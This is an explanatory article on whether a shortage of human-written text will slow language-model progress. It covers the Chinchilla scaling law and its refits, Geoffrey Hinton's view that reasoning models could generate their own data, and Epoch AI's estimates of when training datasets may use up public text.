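# Data shortage as a limit on AI progress and scientific research: Geoffrey Hinton's view and the evidence

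## What is training data, and why could a shortage slow AI?

Training data are the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. People wrote most of that text for other reasons over many years, and they add to it slowly, while the computing power that AI companies use for training has grown several-fold a year. Researchers disagree about whether the slow growth of text will hold back language models. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, expects diminishing returns when data run out, but he thinks systems that can reason may generate their own data.

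A language model reads text in units called tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of them. Training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model's only task is to predict the next token, repeatedly, across an enormous body of text.

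Suppose a page contains the words "She put the kettle on to make tea", and the model is given the text as far as "make". It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If "tea" received only 5 per cent, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that "tea" would receive a little more in that place next time. Ordinary writing can serve as training data without anyone labelling it, because the page already contains the correct next token. The prediction error, called the loss, is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 5 per cent gives a loss of 3.0 and one of 60 per cent gives 0.5, so a lower loss means better predictions.

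Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, about six per parameter for each token. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, compute C is therefore about 6ND.

After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, such as writing a program or solving a problem, and receives a score. The training procedure then adjusts the system to score higher. Much of the data at this stage comes from the system's own attempts. The formulas that follow describe only pretraining.

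### The scaling law

Until 2022, developers spent extra compute mostly on larger models. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires little more than three times as much text, so hardly anyone would have worried about running out.

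Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of a budget in three ways. In one they held the size of the model fixed and varied the text. In another they held compute fixed and varied the size, which produced a clear valley: a model that is too small has too little capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text for its budget. Lastly they fitted a formula, a scaling law, to all the final losses:

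L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain whether the next person will make tea or coffee. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, and only more text shrinks it. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit.

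All three methods led to nearly the same recommendation, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. The two models differed in some other details of training, and they were the only comparable pair at that scale, so the comparison supports the recommendation but does not establish the exact ratio.

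The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding had then made matters worse: printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 throws the data term off by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The faulty constants even implied some 70 tokens per parameter, against the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves used. The refit gives

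L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and agrees with a ratio of about 20. The digits suggest more precision than there is (the standard error on 2085 is 1293).

### What happens when only the model grows

As an example, the table applies the refitted formula to Chinchilla at its actual size, and then with ten times the parameters, ten times the data, or both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Loss |
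|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.931 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |
| no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.892 |

At first, multiplying either the parameters or the data by ten helps almost equally. But if the data stays fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss can never fall below 1.892, however large the model becomes, and the first tenfold increase in parameters achieves more than half of the possible reduction. A model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 1.886, which is lower than any model can reach on the smaller dataset.

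These small differences matter. The same formula gives 2.000 for Gopher, only 0.026 more than Chinchilla, but the two models' exam scores were more than seven points apart.

The general pattern behind these numbers has held up, but the details are less reliable. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had, by up to 15 per cent, but that the ratio of about 20 held under every interpretation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the formula to two newer collections of training runs and found errors of several per cent where model size and data are most out of balance. The gain from 1.974 to 1.929 is only about 2 per cent, smaller than those errors, so the table shows the form of the relationship better than it forecasts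 any real model. They attribute the error to the formula adding the two penalties, because in their measurements increasing model size and data together lowers the loss more than the sum allows. Extra text therefore helps a larger model more. Their corrected formula still has a floor on the loss when the amount of data is fixed.

Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula's D does not distinguish the tokens a model has processed from the unique tokens available, and that the formula cannot represent a large model memorising a small dataset. The floor of 1.892 therefore applies to a single pass through the 1.4 trillion tokens. Further passes over the same text would lower it by some amount.

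### Why a hundredfold budget needs about ten times the data

The relation between compute and data follows from the formula in a few steps. Fix the compute, so that N times D is constant, and shift the split slightly: 1 per cent more parameters, 1 per cent fewer tokens. The model term falls by about a per cent of itself and the data term rises by about b per cent of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel, which means

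a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

If the exponents a and b are equal, the ratio D/N must equal (B/A)^(1/a), which is the same at every compute budget. If we call this ratio k, then D = kN and C = 6kN², so parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute. For example, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

When the exponents differ, data needs grow as C^(a/(a+b)). The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues makes that power 0.487, so 100 times the compute needs 9.4 times the data. In the newer fits of the same formula by Videau and colleagues, the exponents are also close, at 0.34 and 0.31 for one collection of runs and 0.27 and 0.24 for the other. Their corrected formula gives about eight times the data on one collection and about twelve on the other. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) presents a theory in which both exponents are one third,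 which yields the square root exactly, and checks the result against the Chinchilla runs and one of the newer collections. With these exponents, the part of the loss above E shrinks only with the sixth root of compute, so 100 times the compute, with all the data it needs, roughly halves that part.

So the square root is a good rule for growth, but the absolute amount is much less certain, because small errors in the exponents add up over a long extrapolation. For training runs of 10^26 operations (about 170 times Chinchilla's) or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 operations, that is 8 to 26 trillion tokens.

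### The shortage argument

With the scaling law in hand, the case that data will slow AI can be set out in premises:

1. To turn growing compute into lower loss efficiently, developers need ever more data.
2. The supply of human text does not keep up with that need.
3. Nothing else can take the place of new human text.
4. Progress in AI depends on lowering the pretraining loss.
5. Therefore, once developers have used the available text, progress slows.

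People who make the argument often leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The conclusion is also only that progress would slow, not that it would stop. In the worked example, a larger model trained on the same text still improved, but each further improvement took more resources.

The growth in data needs has the firmest support, since it follows from the fits just described and the growth of compute. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year, a figure cited in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Data needs grow with the square root of compute, so they slightly more than double each year. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion.

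In practice, developers have used even more text than the rule of 20 suggests. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a company that expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model. Smaller models cost less to run, so the company may train a smaller one on more text. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, learned from about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That comes to about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 160 billion under the rule. But some of the demand for text is a choice, and a developer short of text could go back to larger models and pay more to run them.

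The scaling law doesn't describe the supply of text, so evidence on supply has to come from measurements of how much text exists and how fast people add to it, and from forecasts of when training runs will have used it all.

The premise that nothing can replace new human text is the easiest to refute, because a single good substitute would be enough. Candidates include further training passes over the same text, text written by models, unused kinds of human data, the experience a system gathers by acting and receiving scores, and better training methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three training recipes meant to get more out of limited data and finds that their loss falls with added data at nearly the same rate. If that holds at larger scales, using a better recipe is like multiplying a developer's existing data by a fixed factor. Since data needs double about once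 a year, a recipe worth four times the data would postpone a shortage by about two years.

To judge whether progress depends on pretraining loss at all, we need to look at what models can do and how much of any recent gain came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. A model can get better at proving theorems without getting better at predicting the next word of a web page.

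### Quantity, quality and permission

"Running out of data" can mean different things. The simplest is a shortage of quantity, where people have not written enough text. The formula covers only this kind of shortage, because D is just a count of tokens.

A shortage of quality arises when there are plenty of tokens but a model learns little from most of them. Advertisements, near-copies and garbled pages all count toward D, for example. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected, "speculatively", that larger datasets help only if the data are good. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a more data-efficient model design, describes a shortage of sufficiently high-quality tokens as the emerging bottleneck. Quality also changes how much text a model needs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better.

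Developers may also lack permission to use good text. Large amounts of it may be behind publishers' paywalls, on sites whose owners refuse automated copying, or in private messages and medical records. Law, contracts or privacy restrict its use, so a licence or court ruling can quickly change the supply even if no new text is written. An estimate of all existing text is therefore a poor guide to how much is worth training on, or whose permission a developer would need.

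## What does Geoffrey Hinton say about running out of data?

Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, has spent about half a century studying how neural networks learn, and he worked for Google from 2013 to 2023. He shared his Nobel Prize with John Hopfield, and the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, according to WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025).

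Hinton gave his fullest account of data shortage in a February 2026 interview with the science podcast StarTalk, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He said that for several years, networks got better every time developers made them bigger and gave them more data. The gains were so predictable that a company could work out beforehand whether the next $100 million was worth spending. He called it an open question whether that trend is now petering out. When a presenter asked whether returns eventually shrink even as scale keeps growing, he answered, "You get diminished returns if you run out of data." He didn't say when data would run out or estimate how much text remains.

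That answer agrees with the scaling law, in which a fixed amount of data limits how low the loss can go. But Hinton rejects the shortage argument's third premise, that nothing can replace new human text. He said some networks can generate their own data, and compared them to a plutonium reactor that generates its own fuel. Such a reactor, called a breeder, turns a kind of uranium that can't sustain a chain reaction into plutonium that can. It still needs an initial load of fuel, just as the language models Hinton has in mind need human text to start from.

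### How Go programs got past their teachers

Hinton's argument starts with the board game Go, where early networks learned to predict the move an expert would make in a given position. He said a program that learns this way will never get much better than the experts and will eventually run out of their games. Developers removed both limits by making the program play against itself, because every game then produced new evidence about which moves were good. AlphaGo, the Go program from the Google company DeepMind, became far better than human players this way, but by Hinton's account it also used a large fraction of Google's computers. Self-play therefore replaces scarce data with computing power, which is attractive to a company short of text.

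Hinton argued that language models are still at the stage of copying experts. He compared a model that predicts the next word of a document to a program that predicts an expert's next move, and concluded that neither will ever get much better than the people it copies.

The comparison between Go programs and language models is slightly too simple. A Go program copies players who all have the same skill, while a language model copies doctors, lawyers, programmers and novelists, whose combined knowledge no single writer has. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said in May 2023 that such models know a thousand times as much as a person. The limit he describes must therefore apply to how deeply a model understands any one subject.

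Even there, he seems to think imitation can produce something new. He once asked GPT-4, which had no web access at the time, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster. Hinton argues that a network with relatively few connections can store so much knowledge only by finding what different things have in common, and he regards this as a source of creativity.

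Hinton's description of language models also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has already taken them somewhat beyond copying. In the same interview, he pointed out that a system gets much less information from this method, because it learns only whether its guess was right instead of seeing the right answer. Human text supplies the right answer at every token, so a model learns less from each of its own attempts, even if it can make an unlimited number of them.

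### Learning from contradictions

Hinton said consistency could play the part in language that the rules play in Go, where they settle who won. A model that can reason could work out what follows from some of its beliefs. If it does not believe the conclusion, it has found a contradiction. Hinton said it can then learn by changing its belief about the conclusion, its beliefs about the premises, or the way it reasons. At that point, he said, "You don't need any more external data."

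Suppose a model generates the claims that all mammals bear live young, that the platypus is a mammal, and that the platypus lays eggs. The first two imply that the platypus bears live young, which contradicts the third. This contradiction is a reason to adjust the model's parameters, even without any new documents. The correct repair is to drop the claim about all mammals. But the model would be equally consistent if training instead removed the true claim that the platypus lays eggs. The main difficulty for the proposal is that a contradiction shows that some claim is false, but not which one.

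The beliefs in this example all came from text that people wrote, and so would most of the beliefs in Hinton's scheme. He is in effect proposing that a model infer things that follow from existing text but that no author wrote down. How much this could add depends on how many such inferences there are to make and how often a model would make the right one.

Hinton returned to the idea with more confidence on 21 May 2026, at the Sana AI Summit in the New York Public Library. The host was Sana, a company that makes AI tools for workplaces (Sana, 2026). He said language models could "get hugely smarter without a lot more data", according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His best example was mathematics, where an AI system can make conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. An AI had proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős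 that morning, and Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within ten years.

However, mathematics is the most favourable case he could have chosen, because a mathematician or a program can check a proof line by line and soon catch a wrong repair. Most of a language model's claims about history, law or animals can't be checked this way, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that the method would work for them.

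On both occasions Hinton said that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, agrees with him. In February he recalled a conversation with Hassabis "a few years ago" and said they both strongly believed this was a way to get more data for language. In May he said that Hassabis "thinks the same thing". Both remarks are secondhand evidence of Hassabis's opinion. Hinton also said in February that he believed Gemini, Google's family of language models, was already starting to work this way. He gave no details, and he had left Google almost three years earlier.

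Hinton leaves open whether reasoning can replace every kind of experience. When Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who presents StarTalk, asked whether AI would write the greatest novel, Hinton said that AI systems may need experiences quite like a person's to do things that are very meaningful to people. For example, a digital system can be restored from a saved copy, so it does not face death as a person does. He thought nobody yet knew whether that mattered.

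### Many connections and little experience

Hinton also compares how much data brains and networks learn from. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and a human life lasts two to three billion seconds. That is more than 30,000 connections per second of life. He estimates that a large language model has at most about a trillion connections but thousands of times more experience than a person.

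The second part of the comparison can be checked roughly for language. A person who took in one token every second, without sleeping, would take in three billion tokens in three billion seconds. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion, or 5,000 times as many. The count leaves out everything else a person sees, hears and touches, so it doesn't measure experience as a whole.

Hinton concludes that brains and networks solve different problems. Networks learn by backpropagation, a method that calculates whether to strengthen or weaken each connection, for all connections at once. He considers it extremely good at packing a huge amount of knowledge into few connections. A brain has more than enough connections and needs to learn as much as possible from each experience, which is one reason he suspects it doesn't use backpropagation.

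The scaling law suggests that present methods would work poorly with as many connections and as little data as the brain has. For a network with 100 trillion parameters and three billion tokens, the refitted formula predicts a loss of about 2.54. For Chinchilla, which has less than a thousandth of the parameters, it predicts 1.97. Nearly all of the difference comes from the penalty for too little data. The exact figure means little because the calculation extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, but the calculation illustrates why adding connections alone would not make a network learn as people do.

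People therefore show that a learner can manage with far less text than a language model reads, but Hinton admits that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to change its connections. At the Sana summit, according to Workday, a business-software company, he suggested that one thing current models lack is "fast weights", connection strengths that change quickly and so store recent history efficiently. He believes the brain has them, whereas current models keep their connection strengths fixed while they work through a piece of text.

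Digital networks can share what they learn, which increases their demand for data. In a May 2024 interview, published by Digital Watch as *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton explained that many identical copies of a model can each study a different part of a dataset and then combine what they have learned. This is how GPT-4 could learn from so much of the internet. People can share knowledge only by slow means, such as sentences. Until early 2023, Hinton thought that making computers more like the brain would improve them, but the copies' ability to share changed his mind. Dividing up a dataset helps only as long as there is enough data worth learning from.

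### Did his view change?

In his earlier remarks, Hinton mostly described data as something AI needs more of. In a November 2020 interview, quoted in Slashdot's *AI godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said matching human intelligence would take new ideas and "a massive increase in scale". Asked whether he meant bigger networks or more data, he said both.

By 2023 Hinton was talking about sources beyond text. Brown reported that May that Hinton expected digital intelligence could absorb everything people had created and then start getting direct experience of the world. In a Toronto lecture that autumn, he said networks would learn more as developers added video and "could also learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world", as quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Both suggestions would ease a shortage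 of text by adding information from outside the model.

Hinton comes closer to his later proposal in an undated interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He said that an experienced doctor recognises an illness by intuition, and that when a patient occasionally turns out not to have it, a good doctor uses the mistake to revise those intuitions. The model in the consistency proposal would also learn from its errors, but it would have to find them by reasoning alone, whereas the doctor finds out from the patient.

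Hinton's view changed between 2020, when he asked for much more data, and 2026, when he thought that models could become far smarter without much more. This is partly because the models changed. GPT-3, the large model of 2020, could produce plausible text, but Hinton's consistency proposal was for models that "can do reasoning". He seems to have held the idea for some time before 2026, since he traced it to that earlier conversation with Hassabis. His former student Ilya Sutskever shifted emphasis in the same direction, describing 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the period from 2026 as a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

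Hinton's call for better data is easy to mistake for a comment on scarcity. At the Sana summit he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read with the diaries of serial killers, and said that developers should curate training data much more. Workday presents the remark as part of a response to a "data wall" and claims that unvetted text stalls a model's reasoning, but the reason Hinton gave was that good data would "model decent behavior". He had said much the same in May 2024, when he suggested that the way to make an empathetic model was to train it on data that show empathy.

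Selecting text carefully would leave developers with less of it, but Hinton considers the usual alternative poor. Companies train a model on whatever the web contains and then pay people to rate its answers. In February he compared this to writing a huge program full of bugs and then trying to fix them all.

### The warning about data in science

The best-known warning that a shortage of data holds back AI in science came in October 2024 from David Baker, a biochemist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins. The article that reported it mentions Hinton only as a fellow laureate. The warning is easy to misattribute to Hinton because the two men won different Nobel Prizes in the same week, both for work connected with AI. Hassabis, whom Hinton cites in support of the opposite hope, shared the chemistry prize with Baker.

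Hinton does not appear to have said publicly that a lack of data holds back scientific research. When an interviewer asked him about the state of American science in June 2026, he blamed politics, saying that attacks on leading universities and obstacles for foreign graduate students are undermining it. He said this matters because revolutionary innovations typically come from graduate students in well-informed groups (Callaway, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton*).

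Hinton is optimistic about what AI will do for science and medicine. In the February interview, he said AI could design great new drugs and was already good at suggesting new materials such as alloys. He suspected it would help make solar panels more efficient and absorb carbon dioxide at cement factories and power plants. He also said AI was already better than doctors at diagnosis, particularly when several copies of a model take different roles and discuss a case, an approach he credited to Microsoft. He estimated that wrong diagnoses kill about 200,000 people a year in North America, though he wasn't sure whether that figure included Canada.

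His record on medical forecasts is a reason for caution about the timing. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images. In May 2024 he told Digital Watch that he had been wrong and that it would take another five to ten years. He said this was because medicine is slow to adopt new things and he had overestimated how fast the technology would improve in the short term.

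Several of these hopes depend on data that already exist. He noted that hospitals have a great deal of information about when to discharge patients, and that AI can use it to make better decisions. In both 2023 and 2024, he imagined a doctor who had seen 100 million patients and could draw on all of those cases. The obstacle to building such a system would be getting permission to combine existing patient records.

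New drugs and materials are different, because someone eventually has to make them and see whether they work. A remark Hinton made about philosophy in February applies here. He said that people who disagree in physics do an experiment, but philosophy has no such test, so it can't tell a theory that sounds good but is wrong from one that sounds ridiculous but is right, such as black holes or quantum mechanics. A model that repaired contradictions among its beliefs could similarly end up with a theory that was consistent but wrong, and it couldn't find out without a measurement.

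Research on algorithms can produce its own data because some experiments need only a computer, while researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients. In an interview of 6 October 2026, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton described discussing a 30-year-old algorithm idea with GPT. The AI designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, work that would once have taken him a week. He still chose the question and interpreted the answer.

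Tyson gave a simpler example of the same problem. He said that if he found a new mollusc on a beach, AI would know about it only if he wrote it up and put it online. Tyson then asked whether AI could come up with a new theory of the universe. Hinton said, "I think it will," and cited the analogy between a compost heap and an atom bomb as evidence that AI is good at analogies, but he did not say how it would learn about the mollusc.

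## How much human text exists, and when could AI developers use it up?

Hinton hasn't put a number on the text that remains. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They were 80 per cent confident that language models would begin using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In the paper's first version, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had expected the best text to run out by about 2024.

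The forecast is for the year when a single model's training dataset becomes as large as the whole stock of public human text, leaving its developer no more to add. Training doesn't consume text, so any number of developers can train models on the same page.

### How Epoch AI counted the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so for the 2024 version Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google's search index holds. They chose 100 words, measured how common each one is in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many pages Google reports for it. For example, if 1 per cent of the sampled pages contain a word and Google reports 2.5 billion pages for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put the text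 on those pages at about 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 a page.

This count could be wrong for several reasons. Google's programming interface reported about twice as many results as its ordinary search page did for the same words. The English share of the web is also uncertain. About 45 per cent of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, are in English, but an observatory of online languages puts the share for the whole web at about 20 per cent. If the observatory is right, the true total could be up to 2.25 times as large.

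The index has also not grown steadily over the past decade, although the number of internet users rises by about 1.8 per cent a year. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear, or Google may keep its index at a fixed size and drop the least useful pages. In either case, the count covers what a search engine can find at one moment and misses text that people posted and later lost.

Two adjustments turn this raw count into an estimate of usable text. Much web text is too poor to train on, which lowers the total, but a model can learn from good text more than once, which raises it. Villalobos and colleagues treat repeated training on the same text as equivalent to having two to five times as much text. Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore measures how much training the text can support. Dividing it by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct good text,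 between 12 and 29 per cent of the raw count.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues judged the quality of text by its source. They counted books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, open-source code and web pages recommended by readers as high quality, because people had checked that the text was useful. They estimated that there were up to 1.8 trillion words in digitised books, 1 trillion in papers and 4.2 trillion in code. These three sources supplied 30 to 50 per cent of the high-quality text in existing datasets, so the researchers scaled up from them to estimate a total stock of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. They assumed this stock would grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year, in line with the world economy.

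Training datasets were growing much faster than the stock of high-quality text. If that trend continued, they would use up the stock by mid-2024 on the central estimate, with a 90 per cent interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The stock of text of any quality was far larger and far less certain, at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, and was expected to run out between 2030 and 2050.

The forecast of demand was about right. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That is more than the central estimate of all the good text in existence, so either the estimate was too low or Meta used text that the 2022 definition excluded.

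By then, two findings had changed the estimate. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text can be better than hand-picked collections, and since there is so much more of it, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of good text fivefold. Further work had shown that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, the two changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase to 300 trillion. The central date moved only four years later, to 2028, even though the estimated stock was about thirty times as large.

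### From a stock to a date

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by combining two methods. The first extends the past growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The second projects growth in training compute and uses the scaling law to calculate how much data that compute requires. By the second method, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations, a size they expected developers to reach in 2028.

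More recent figures for compute point to the same year. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At that rate, a run a hundred times as large would follow in 2.9 years. If some of Grok 4's compute was used for reinforcement learning, which needs little human text, the date would be somewhat later.

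After that date, a developer could still train larger models on a fixed dataset. Using the refitted scaling law, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the gains could at most equal those from a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited data. But achieving them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and they would level off after three to six years of slowing progress.

### Overtraining

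The 2028 date is based on the assumption that developers train models on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text to cut running costs, as Meta did with Llama 3. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the recommended 20.

Overtraining brings the date forward. Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so raising D/N by a factor of k at fixed compute requires √k times as much data. Fivefold overtraining therefore needs 2.2 times the data, and hundredfold overtraining needs ten times. Demand for data slightly more than doubles each year, so fivefold overtraining brings the date forward by about one year and hundredfold overtraining by nearly three. Villalobos and colleagues give 2027 and 2025 for these two cases.

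To find out how much overtraining would pay, they modelled a company that chooses the size of its model, its dataset and its price to earn the largest profit:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

The company sells I tokens at a price of P each, measured in compute. Producing one token takes 2N operations, or about two per parameter, and training takes 6ND. Sales rise when the model improves and fall when the price goes up. Training and running the model share one compute budget.

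The most profitable amount of overtraining depends heavily on how customers respond to price and quality. If a 1 per cent higher price loses the company about 1.1 per cent of its sales, the most profitable ratio is close to the usual 20. If it loses 2 per cent, fivefold overtraining is most profitable. The figure approaches a hundredfold only if customers are even more sensitive to both price and quality. The researchers tried out assumed values for these sensitivities rather than measuring them. They also left out the cost of gathering data, which would probably rise as text became scarce and make overtraining less attractive. The hundredfold case is best read as an extreme, and no developer disclosed a dataset close to 300 trillion tokens in 2025.

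### What developers have disclosed

The table compares some disclosed datasets with the central estimate of the stock. RedPajama-Data-v2 is a dataset the company Together.ai released for others to train on, and DBRX is a model from the software company Databricks.

| Model or dataset | Year | Tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% |
| RedPajama-Data-v2 | 2023 | 30 trillion | 10% |
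| DBRX | 2024 | 12 trillion | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 2025 | Not disclosed | Unknown |

There is little public evidence about later models. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts the training datasets of leading models at "tens of trillions of tokens". Its chart of dataset sizes includes a few models from 2025, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Olmo 3 from the nonprofit institute Ai2. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the dataset sizes of several of their most expensive models.

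Compute gives a rough idea of how much text such models might use. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, all spent on pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 41 trillion tokens, or 14 per cent of the estimated stock. With fivefold overtraining, it would need about 91 trillion, or 30 per cent. Either total could include several passes over the same text.

### A worked projection

Llama 3 gives a firm starting point for a projection of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. If datasets grow by a factor g each year and the stock S stays fixed, the number of years until a dataset matches the stock is

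ln(S / 15 trillion) / ln(g)

The table starts from the 2.4-fold trend, a growth of 140 per cent a year, and then halves it to 70 per cent.

| Usable stock | Yearly growth of datasets | Years from April 2024 | Date of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 2.4-fold | 3.4 | Autumn 2027 |
| 600 trillion | 2.4-fold | 4.2 | Mid-2028 |
| 300 trillion | 1.7-fold | 5.6 | End of 2029 |
| 600 trillion | 1.7-fold | 7.0 | Early 2031 |
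| 100 trillion | 2.4-fold | 2.2 | Mid-2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.4-fold | 4.8 | Early 2029 |

Doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months, but halving the growth rate of datasets delays it by more than two years. Even moving from the bottom to the top of the stock's 90 per cent interval, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, shifts the date by less than three years. The forecast depends more on whether developers keep enlarging their datasets than on how large the web is.

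Growth of 70 per cent a year is quite plausible. It almost exactly matches the rate Villalobos and colleagues measured in 2022, when the largest language datasets were doubling every 15.8 months. Chip supply could also hold down demand for data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training compute slowed to that pace, data needs would grow by about 60 per cent a year under the square-root rule.

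The disclosed figures don't yet show which growth rate is right. The faster rate would have produced a dataset of about 66 trillion tokens by the end of 2025 and the slower one about 37 trillion, and both fit the description "tens of trillions". By October 2026 the estimates would be further apart, at about 130 trillion and 56 trillion, so we could learn a lot from one frank disclosure by a leading developer.

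### What people claim about exhaustion

Stanford HAI's AI Index cites one set of projections from Epoch AI in which, "under certain assumptions", text could run out between 2026 and 2032. It doesn't add a new estimate. It also reports, without endorsing it, leading researchers' public claim that good human text is already exhausted, a state they call "peak data".

The Living Library, a website that summarises research, left out the reference to assumptions and added that AI's growth may be "approaching a structural ceiling". The omission matters because the projected date depends most on the assumption that datasets keep growing rapidly. Villalobos and colleagues were also more hopeful, expecting developers to find other sources of data and more efficient methods in time to keep improving their models.

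Elon Musk went further, claiming that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, which disputes the idea. Taken literally, the claim doesn't fit the disclosed figures. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were 10 to 25 per cent of the distinct good text implied by Epoch's estimate. But undisclosed datasets may be much larger, and a developer can run out of text it is able and willing to use long before it has used all the text on the web.

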